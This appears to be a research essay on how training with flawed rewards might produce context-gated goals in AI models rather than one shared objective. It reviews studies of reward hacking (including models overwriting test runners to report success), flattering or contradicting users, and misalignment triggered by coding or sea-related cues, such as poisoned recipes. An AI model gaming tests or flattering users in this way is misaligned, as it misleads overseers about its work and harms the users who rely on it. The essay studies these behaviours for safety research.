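In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) uses agreement between gradients to explain why neural networks generalise when they could memorise their training data. Similar examples have similar gradients. The overall gradient is the sum of the examples' gradients, so it is largest in directions where many of them reinforce each other, and the parameters change fastest in those directions. Training is therefore biased towards changes that help many examples at once.

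Suppose a network could improve its answer on example $a$ in two equally good ways, one of which also helps on example $b$, and that $b$ likewise has one way of its own. Write $s$ for the push towards the shared improvement, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ for the pushes towards the private ones. Adding up the two examples gives

$$(p_a + s) + (p_b + s) = p_a + 2s + p_b$$

so the shared improvement gets twice the push of either private one.

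The same reasoning works with contexts in place of examples. Suppose the intended signal earns full reward in all $d$ contexts, and each context $e$ also has a shortcut that gives the same answers throughout training. The model puts weight $w_0$ on the intended signal and $a_e$ on the shortcut. Let $b$ be how strongly the network already represents the shortcut and its context, relative to the intended signal. The loss in context $e$ is then $\tfrac12(1 - w_0 - b\,a_e)^2$, and ordinary training on the average loss, starting from zero, ends at

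$$w_0 = \frac{d}{d + b^2}, \qquad b\,a_e = \frac{b^2}{d + b^2}$$

If $b = 1$, each shortcut ends up with a third of the influence in its own context when there are two contexts, but less than 5% when there are 21. A strict AND-mask would remove the rest, because only one context pushes on each $a_e$. This is the most favourable case for cancelling, since ordinary training has already removed most of the shortcuts' influence.

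The result is sensitive to $b$. If $b = 3$, the shortcut's share is 82% with two contexts and 30% with 21. The result also depends on the intended signal earning full reward. If passing the tests earns extra reward that useful code does not, the intended signal can't account for the extra. Ordinary training then eventually learns the shortcut, because adding contexts weakens the push toward it but doesn't cancel it.

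Chatterjee's experiments show something similar. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten training digits, with between a quarter and all of the labels randomised. The digits with intact labels share patterns that the mislabelled ones lack, and the network learned the intact digits faster, as the hypothesis predicts. But it eventually fit every mislabelled digit too. When a quarter or half of the labels were randomised, most of the improvement in the first few steps came from the intact digits, after which the mislabelled digits accounted for most of it.

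Changing the update rule stopped the memorising. In a second experiment, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme gradients for each parameter in every batch of 100 examples. Clipping at least the two largest and two smallest kept training accuracy from rising above the share of correct labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a linear toy problem in which each update follows the median of the examples' gradients instead of their sum. This removes every direction that only one example supports, which eliminates the gap between training and test performance.

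The hypothesis is weaker as an argument about contexts. Chatterjee expects shared directions to generalise because they would barely change if one example were missing. But the same is true of a context-specific confounder, since thousands of coding problems can support it, and it would disappear only if the whole coding context were missing. The evidence is also limited. Chatterjee tested only simple networks on MNIST, and acknowledges that the similarity between examples changes during training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes later work by Chatterjee and Zielinski as finding that the connection between aligned gradients and generalisation "is complicated".

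### One mechanism can cost less than many

Weight decay gives a different reason to expect a shared objective. It penalises large weights, so it favours mechanisms that get the same effect from smaller ones. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to answer new examples correctly. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces confident outputs with a small parameter norm (the overall size of its weights). In their account, a mechanism that generalises is slower to learn than memorisation but more efficient. Once it exists, training can lower the loss further by strengthening it and weakening the memorised answers.

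The general mechanism's efficiency doesn't depend on the number of examples, while memorising becomes less efficient with each one added. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Their experiments supported this prediction. A network that had already generalised went back to memorising when they trained it further on a dataset well below the critical size. Near the critical size, a network improved late in training but reached only 83% test accuracy.

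If this carries over to goals, a shared objective should win once there are enough contexts. Let $S$ be the cost of the shared objective, $G$ the cost of each context-gated goal and $D$ the cost of the context detector. The patchwork is cheaper as long as

$$D + dG < S$$

With $S = 10$, $G = 1$ and $D = 3$, for example, it has the lower total for up to six contexts. Adding contexts would then help even without cancelling. Later training on fewer contexts could undo the benefit, as it did for the networks that returned to memorising.

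The comparison is less favourable for language models, because a context-gated goal applies across a whole context. A million extra coding problems make memorising much less efficient but don't affect the efficiency of a goal like "pass the tests". $D$ is probably close to zero for a pretrained model, which can already tell code from conversation. Weight decay also acts slowly, so even a real difference in efficiency might have little effect during a short final stage.

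The intended objective could also be the less efficient one. In a simulation with hand-built mechanisms, Varma and colleagues made the general mechanism less efficient than the memorising one, and the general mechanism never developed. Working out what a user needs may take much more machinery than matching a few tests and agreeing with people. A mechanism that works out what the current grader rewards would also be general, and efficiency doesn't favour the intended one over it.

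### Wrapper-minds and contextual heuristics

Another argument for a single objective is based on what a capable agent would need. It concerns wrapper-minds, which nostalgebraist (2022) describes in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* as systems with one fixed goal and an outermost process that chooses which of their abilities to use to pursue it. In an earlier essay, *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asks why training would produce a wrapper-mind. Humans became far more capable than other apes without being wrapper-minds. Their goals change over time, and abilities like planning work for many different goals.

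*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a forum essay, argues that sufficiently varied training would still push agents toward one shared objective. Heuristics are often faster than explicit planning, and together they can do well in familiar settings. But whatever proxy goal they add up to, a diverse enough set of environments will include one where the proxy and the reward favour different actions, and training will then correct the agent. An agent that explicitly pursues the reward function needs no such corrections.

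In the discussion below the essay, its author also argues from limited memory. If the environments are too varied for an agent to store heuristics for all of them, it has to generate new ones as it goes. The generator then needs a standard for what the new heuristics should achieve, and training will tend to make that standard the reward.

Commenters on the essay raise several objections:

- An agent with some other goal could understand the reward function and satisfy it as a means to an end. Training could not distinguish this agent from one that wanted the reward.
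- The generator could be a tool that contextual heuristics call on when something is unfamiliar, with no fixed goal above them.
- Forming the goal "win this game of Go" on seeing a Go board may take less space than storing a reward function and deriving the goal from it.
- If "sufficiently diverse" just means diverse enough to produce an agent that pursues the reward, the argument is circular.

The memory argument for a general standard is the better of the two because it doesn't depend on perfect training. But it applies only when contexts outnumber the heuristics an agent can store. The 21 kinds of task in NVIDIA's training seem few enough for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters to have a separate goal for each.

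The argument also predicts a different goal from the one cancelling is meant to produce. Its author accepts that real training would produce a proxy for the reward function, and expects the proxy to get closer to that function as training becomes more varied. If the reward is flawed, a closer proxy reproduces more of its flaws. In the example where graders reward $u + kz$, an agent that pursued the reward perfectly would flatter users in one context and contradict them in the other.

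Two replies to *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* express very different expectations about an agent's goals. Rob Bensinger compares an agent with unstable goals to a woman who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Each self has reason to restrain the other, or the two could agree to merge into one agent with a compromise goal. Quintin Pope expects learning systems to have a continuous spread of values that depends strongly on the situation and changes as they encounter new situations. Bensinger's mechanism could plausibly unify the goals of a system that can modify itself, but the compromise would still include any flaws in the original goals.

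### Coherent preferences for old goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what small agents pursue outside their training. They trained networks from scratch to reach a target object in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. The 12 possible targets combined three colours and four shapes. Agents trained on one target for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second for another 3 million. Including variations with a distracting object in the maze, they trained 298 agents.

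For the test, each maze contained two objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a target. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one the agent reached first. Then they gave every object a score $V$ for each agent, with the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. The training reward did not determine these choices, so this is decent evidence that an agent's behaviour in new situations can follow one consistent ranking instead of a set of unrelated habits. The evidence comes from one kind of task and one kind of network, with one training run per agent.

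A coherent agent can still have an unintended goal. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents without distractors, features found only in the first target still scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

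Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent variables $w$, and gives an object with features $\phi$ the value $\phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ represents how readily the agent learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. Training on a target $\phi$ until nothing more changes takes the variables from $w_{\text{old}}$ to

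$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is the value at which the target is attractive enough that training stops. The numerator is the value that the target still lacks. Training adds only that amount, and only along the target's own direction, so earlier preferences in other directions survive. The result is close to the linear formula for fine-tuning from Shachaf and colleagues, in which new data leave undetected weights unchanged.

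A small example shows how the agent can end up preferring the old target. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, $\tau = 1$, and the agent trains first on red diamonds and then on red crosses.

| Values after training on | Red | Diamond | Cross | A red diamond | A red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

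The second stage stops once a red cross is worth 1, which leaves red diamonds worth more. The agent's preferences are coherent, and it earns its reward in every training maze because those mazes contain no diamonds. The values of $S$ that Brown and Young fitted give the same order of preference.

The model used 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. Error here is KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted choice frequencies differ from the actual ones. A version that used only the last target had an error of 0.204, so the earlier targets mattered. A version that left out the order of the targets did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153.

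Cancelling conflicting updates in the second stage would probably not have removed the old preferences, because a maze with nothing blue in it produces no update against a preference for blue. The experiment also did not test for context-gated goals, because Brown and Young varied the objects but not the kind of maze. An agent that sought red objects in one kind of maze and blue ones in another could be coherent within each.

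### Rare situations that separate two goals

If training includes situations where the intended goal and a proxy lead to different behaviour, the reward can push the agent towards the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common those situations have to be. In their maze game, Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner can behave differently only in levels where the cheese is away from its usual corner. They varied the share $\alpha$ of such levels in training between 0.001% and 10%, and tested the agents only on levels of that kind.

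Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels produced agents that went to the corner until $\alpha$ reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is a dish that usually has the cheese on it, 1% was enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy. One of the paper's theorems explains why rare levels can have no effect on which agent training produces. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average return of an agent that always pursues the proxy is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training that accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return may therefore produce this one whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

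They compared this with training that selects levels by regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible return on a level. For policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ it is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels become more common in its training. A second theorem is that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

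Real algorithms only approximate this, but they still helped a lot. With $\alpha$ at 1%, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese in Cheese in the Corner. The most advanced method, which also makes small random edits to levels, succeeded in all three of the study's games even with $\alpha$ at 0.001% when it could calculate regret exactly. If the edits could create levels that separate the goals, this method could succeed even when training began with no such levels.

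Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. A graph algorithm can find this for a maze, but not for a request for advice. The alternative was to estimate regret from the best return so far on the same level. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy goal is to collect more keys than there are chests to open, these estimates were so misleading that the advanced method did worse than ordinary training.

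Selecting by regret amplifies the few situations where the agent fails, which is almost the opposite of an agreement rule that discards updates only a few contexts support. If each level counted as a context, a strict mask would tend to block the correction the mouse needs, because levels with the cheese in the corner do little to favour the cheese over the corner.

Selecting levels by regret can also go wrong when rewards are flawed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal on levels where the true goal and the proxy differ. If a flawed test gives full marks to broken code, an honest agent can have high regret for not exploiting the flaw, and selecting by regret would then train it to do so.

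### When a context detector is cheap enough to win

In the model with $d$ contexts and redundant shortcuts, a shortcut has more influence than the intended signal in its own context when $b^2 > d$, where $b$ is how strongly the network represents the shortcut and its context relative to the intended signal. This means $b$ must exceed about 1.4 with two contexts and about 4.6 with 21. So it is reasonable to expect a shared objective if it earns all the available reward in many contexts and the network does not already represent the shortcuts much more strongly than the intended signal.

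Differences in strength can be large. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the quantity that corresponds to $b^2$ was 8.9 for the cross shape and 1.6 for the colour black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. Although both agents' rewards treated colour and shape alike, an agent trained on red crosses generalised mainly to other crosses, while one trained on red diamonds generalised mainly to other red objects.

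Pretraining probably makes both a shared objective and context-dependent goals easier for a language model to learn. It gives the model a concept of what people want, but also an easy way to recognise coding and chat, and some habits of deferring to the user. Nobody appears to have measured the relative size of these effects, which could easily differ from one confounder to another. Maze agents that start from random weights have to learn to recognise everything, so experiments on them may lead us to underestimate how easily a language model can make a goal depend on context.

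The condition $b^2 > d$ also stops mattering when a shortcut gets reward that the intended objective cannot. Under ordinary training, the shortcut's influence then grows at a rate proportional to $b^2/d$, so with 21 contexts and $b = 1$ the shortcut takes 21 times as long to learn as the intended signal. Stopping training early could keep its influence small, and a strict mask could block it if no combination of the shortcut and a context cue produces agreement. Most of the flawed rewards that motivate cancelling are of this kind because they reward broken code and flattery that a helpful assistant would not produce.

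## Context-dependent behaviour in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning experiments show that a language model can behave well in one context and badly in another with the same weights. In the experiments described here, researchers mixed good and bad training data, added explanations to the training prompts or trained on flawed rewards, and then varied the test prompts. None of the experiments filtered gradients, so they do not show how often cancelling would produce context-dependent behaviour.

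These studies also don't necessarily show context-gated *goals*. A model could instead have a context-specific habit, a response that some cue triggers without the model steering towards any outcome. The difference should appear when the usual response stops working. If test files can no longer be overwritten, a model with the goal of passing tests should look for another way to pass, while a model with a habit of overwriting test files should try that and stop. Most of these studies scored single replies to questions, which makes goals and habits hard to distinguish.

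### Poisoned recipes and insecure code

A model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can start behaving badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether common remedies remove this problem or only hide it. They call misalignment *conditional* if it appears only when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data.

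In one of their experiments, every fish or seafood recipe in the training data contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned fish dishes. Then they asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each. None of the questions requested a recipe, and each had an ordinary version and a sea-related one. The table gives GPT-4o's rates of misaligned answers to three of the questions after training on the 20% mix.

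| Question | Ordinary version | Sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Which historical figures to invite to a dinner party (or a seafood one) | 0% | 1.4% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Developers who relied on that test and the ordinary questions would have thought the model was safe. GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even after training on the 10% mix.

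GPT-4o had learned more than a habit of adding poison to recipes, since its harmful answers were about topics such as money and boredom. But fewer than one in ten of its answers to these sea-related questions were misaligned. This looks more like a slightly higher chance of playing a harmful character in sea-related contexts than a goal that takes over whenever fish are mentioned.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues combined two very different datasets, insecure code and helpful answers to chat prompts. At test time, they asked the ordinary questions either alone or after a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. These are the average rates of misaligned answers.

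| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding-style prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Other coding cues, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised the rate of misalignment. Including 10% benign chat in the fine-tuning data was enough to make GPT-4o look safe on ordinary questions, but even 80% only slightly reduced misalignment under the coding-style prompt.

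A model with two weights shows why mixing can have this effect. Let $w$ be a general tendency to misbehave and $v$ an extra tendency that acts only in coding. A fraction $p$ of the data is insecure code, with a target of 1, and the rest is benign chat, with a target of 0. The loss is

$$L = \frac{p}{2}\,(1 - w - v)^2 + \frac{1-p}{2}\,w^2$$

If all the data are insecure code, gradient descent from zero increases both weights equally and ends at $w = v = \tfrac12$. The model then misbehaves everywhere, but more in coding. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in the original experiments on insecure code, where its rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. If the data include any amount of benign chat, the only minimum is $w = 0$, $v = 1$. The chat data suppress the general tendency $w$, and the gated tendency $v$ grows until it accounts for all the insecure code.

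The chat data never produce updates that oppose $v$, so a strict AND-mask is the only rule tried on the toy assistant that would block $v$. Such a mask might do better than ordinary training on the same data if the network kept the two tendencies in separate weights.

Real models were less regular than this. On some questions, misalignment under the coding-style prompt was most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and less common at higher shares. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and concluded that the pattern was not noise.

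### Safety training in only one context

Developers might instead notice the bad behaviour after training and try to correct it. Dubiński and colleagues simulated this by training GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of benign chat. Afterwards the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding-style prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions, and most of these came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

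This is a real difference, but fewer than one answer in 200 was misaligned, far below the 22.3% that remained when benign data made up 80% of a single mix. The two-weight model wrongly predicts that later chat training would leave $v$ unchanged. The chat training presumably changed it through shared parameters, as can happen to inactive pretrained features. A gate can therefore fade even when later training never includes its context.

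Far more misalignment survived in a reinforcement-learning study at Anthropic that Dubiński and colleagues summarise. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training on chat-like prompts to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

Of these results, this one most resembles the assistant with two flawed rewards, because training on rewards produced the bad behaviour and the correction covered only one context. Agentic tests are also more informative about goals than single questions, since a model may have to take several steps towards an outcome. But the fact that misalignment persisted in agentic tests doesn't by itself show that one goal was behind it.

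### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Because the model is following an instruction when it misbehaves, training puts less pressure on it to misbehave in general. Developers are deliberately making the behaviour depend on context, and they hope that nothing except the instruction triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in their reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude models.

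Prompts other than the one used in training often elicit the trained behaviour too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under "You are a direct, honest assistant", although neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of harmful advice under the same malicious prompt. It gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt, though that prompt openly asks for malice. Similarity between the model's internal states was a better predictor than similarity in wording of which other prompts would elicit misaligned answers.

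A gate can also require two cues together. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 harmless examples. When a question asked for that format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating the training data with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten training runs. But the models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when both the format and the inoculation prompt were present. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often had this effect. Without the format, the models behaved normally.

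It is hard to predict which prompts will open such a gate. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these models never claimed to be Hitler, while others, differing only in the random seed, did so 90% of the time. Models trained with another inoculation prompt returned to the persona only under very similar prompts.

Most of these experiments were *off-policy*, meaning that the model learned from answers it had not written. Reinforcement learning is normally *on-policy*, because the model learns from its own attempts. To test whether this difference mattered, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, under a prompt that asked for them, and then asked it the standard open-ended questions under the same prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of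 the time when it had written them itself. With self-written answers, prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning also no longer triggered any misalignment.

On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning behind each training answer cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reward training usually includes both on-policy data and reasoning, so the gates it produces may be weaker and narrower than those in most of these experiments. This is an extrapolation, because Dubiński and colleagues did no reinforcement learning.

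Fine-tuning can make a behaviour depend on a cue that has no bearing on it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a trait *conditionalized* to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger with the pattern than under a varied set of prompts without it. They trained models under fixed prompts unrelated to the trait, then tested them without those prompts. In one case, training on bad medical advice caused less emergent misalignment when the training prompt included a chess player's persona. Training with many rewordings of the inoculation prompt weakened the dependence on the prompt, which restored wanted traits but usually brought back unwanted ones too.

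Riché and Warncke conclude that changing the context between training and testing sometimes explains at least part of inoculation's apparent benefit. Their evidence is uneven. Each result comes from one training run, and in a set-up that taught models to write in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise *better*. Still, the evidence suggests that almost any fixed difference between training contexts could become a cue.

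Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a way to control such gates more closely. In their training data, 95% of examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% showed only the wanted one. They repeated the clean examples to fill a quarter of the training positions and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Compared with models trained with the inoculation prompt on every example, these models showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts in all six set-ups, and on average kept more of the wanted trait.

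The unwanted trait still appeared on request. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the bad examples under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the trait became less common under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also trained models to show the trait when a password accompanied the inoculation prompt, and it was much rarer with either the password or the prompt alone. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a language model to respond to a combination of cues, as in the earlier example where a confounder multiplied by a context cue passed the agreement rules.

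The traits in that study included writing in capital letters, poetic style and sycophancy, which are habits more than goals. For the password, the training data also contained clean examples with a wrong password or none, which taught the model where the boundary was. Ordinary training on coding and chat would contain few such contrasts, so any gates it produced would probably be looser.

Attempts to tie bad behaviour to an invented word have had mixed results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special "quarantine" token, but English synonyms for the token and prompts that negated it often triggered the behaviour too. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used a learned label. No typed prompt brought back much of a reward-hacking trait, but the method failed on two other tasks.

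### Accidental cues in blocks of training data

Models also learn cues that nobody chose. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate blocks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If prompts in one block happen to share a style, the model may learn to produce that block's behaviour whenever a prompt has that style.

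A search tool built to look for such failures found examples in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then gave 13 as the correct sum. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but accepted "Isn't 2+5=7?" every time. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, but small differences in wording determined whether it contradicted the user. Because the tool searches for failures, its results don't show how often they occur in normal use.

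The training data for these commercial models are not public, so Murray and colleagues traced causes only in Tülu 3, an open model. It sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with computer code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training prompts, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset. The model was also trained to reject false claims about inventions, such as James Watt inventing the airplane, in about 250 other prompts. Tülu 3 then denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

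Murray and colleagues then trained new models on altered data. Removing the examples about false inventions, or adding examples that accepted true ones, made the mistaken denials less common. This is good evidence that the data caused the behaviour, although the new models did not go through the later stages of reward training.

For Tülu 3 itself, Murray and colleagues could compare versions from before and after those stages. Some cues became weaker and others stronger, but they generally did not disappear. In one case, maths problems written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, led the model to write code for a mathematics tool it could not use and then invent the output. This made its answers less accurate, yet the behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning on maths problems.

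These are almost certainly habits, since writing code in response to "elucidate" serves no evident purpose. Similarly, in Tülu 3's data, 93% of the two-part maths problems in one format ended with "I hope it is correct", and the model learned to end its own solutions that way. But these habits support the earlier guess that context detectors are easy for a language model to learn, since one unusual word can change the kind of answer it gives.

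### Good behaviour in the wrong context

A model can also fail to separate contexts that call for different behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was appropriate in its context. One dataset was about selecting animals by sex, which is normal in breeding, and its test questions were about men and women in situations such as hiring. Another contained advice to keep and share research data, and its test questions were about app users' private data.

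Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after it, and those about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The increase was mostly confined to the domain the model was trained on, so scores on general safety tests barely changed. In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably lower the rate, but 50 good examples about users' data were enough to return it to its original level.

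These rates are probably higher than developers would see in practice, because Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates but left them well above their original levels. A smaller effect also appeared with an existing dataset, Dolly. Models trained on 391 of its examples that involved choosing between options gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random examples.

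The models seem to have learned overly broad habits, such as recommending that people keep data. This is a problem for premise 3, because every training example was good and there was no flawed reward to cancel. Updates from several contexts where keeping data is right could agree completely, and they would strengthen the recommendation without teaching the model when that advice is wrong. In the privacy experiment, the improvement came from data from the context where the habit did harm.

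### Reward hacking that stayed narrow

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used only reinforcement learning and got a more reassuring result. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks with hackable rewards, which a model could earn through exploits instead of doing the task, and did not tell the models about the exploits.

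Both models learned to hack the rewards. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also attempted hacks more often in new environments, including a chess environment where they could cheat. But Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no other misalignment. Misalignment scores stayed close to zero on questions about values and on agentic tests of behaviour such as sabotage, except for one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed even before training. Telling the models during training that hacking was evil and unacceptable did not make them more broadly misaligned.

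The same two models do become broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest several explanations for the difference. The hacks in their environments were varied, nearly all the tasks were in software engineering, and the models had not first been trained on documents that describe reward hacking as a single concept. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak.

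The new environments also provide evidence about whether the models had a goal or a set of habits. A model with the goal of getting reward should have searched each environment for weaknesses, but the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have found the reward function's file and noticed that the function was exploitable. The few times a model did this, it succeeded, but the models usually did not look. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a "toolkit" of hacking strategies and only a slight drive to use them. This is plausible, but the models might also have given up early because they lacked ability or because training slightly penalised long answers.

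*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives another reason to expect habits. It tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, without giving them an intelligible goal. GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 99.7% of its responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% when there was an unresolved choice about what to do. The study also found that seven models came to rely less on the task description during fine-tuning. Behaviour that looks goal-directed may therefore be a response to what the context makes likely.

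Yudelson and Ivanov's result does not rule out conditional misalignment. A commenter asked whether they had tried to elicit misalignment in coding-like contexts or with the training prompts. The post does not report asking the standard questions under either condition, and Dubiński and colleagues' models also looked safe on those questions until the prompts included cues from training.

Reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on documents describing three exploits, then trained it on coding tasks where the exploits worked. In two runs, the model did badly on 65% and 39% of trials on the Frame Colleague test, but gave misaligned answers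 to only 2.5% and 3.5% of the standard questions. This could be a context-gated disposition, but the tests differ in content as well as context. The same model also became slightly more misaligned when the training tasks had no exploits.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that reward hacking increased misalignment on average over four or five runs in a simple open environment, and that inoculation prompting reduced it. Together with Golechha and colleagues' results, this makes it likely that the narrow outcome depends on details of the model and the training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studied tasks in which breaking a rule, such as a limit on what the agent may do, earned more reward. Violations could become frequent even when these tasks were a minority of the training data, so mixing in other tasks did not reliably dilute the behaviour. One-sided pushes from a flawed reward would be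 expected to have this effect.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides two open environments that could be used to test cancelling directly and that closely match the assistant with two flawed rewards. In one, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model can overwrite the tests that evaluate its code. The other is a medical conversation in which part of the reward is for sycophancy. The study uses them to compare penalties for detected hacking with inoculation prompting. Training one model on both environments, with and without a gradient-agreement rule, would show whether cancelling removes the two flaws or leaves each one active in its own context.

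## Behavioural tests with new contexts and changed beliefs

Training scores cannot show whether the assistant has a shared objective, because context-gated goals can earn the same scores. Developers can therefore test the model in a *held-out context*, one they keep out of training and use only for testing. A single test like this can refute a claim about the model's objective, but supporting the claim takes many more tests, and their value depends on how the testers choose the contexts.

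### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning on CoinRun, the game that Parascandolo and colleagues used for imitation. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. Nothing else changes the score. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent earned the same reward by going right as by trying to get the coin, however much the levels otherwise differed. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

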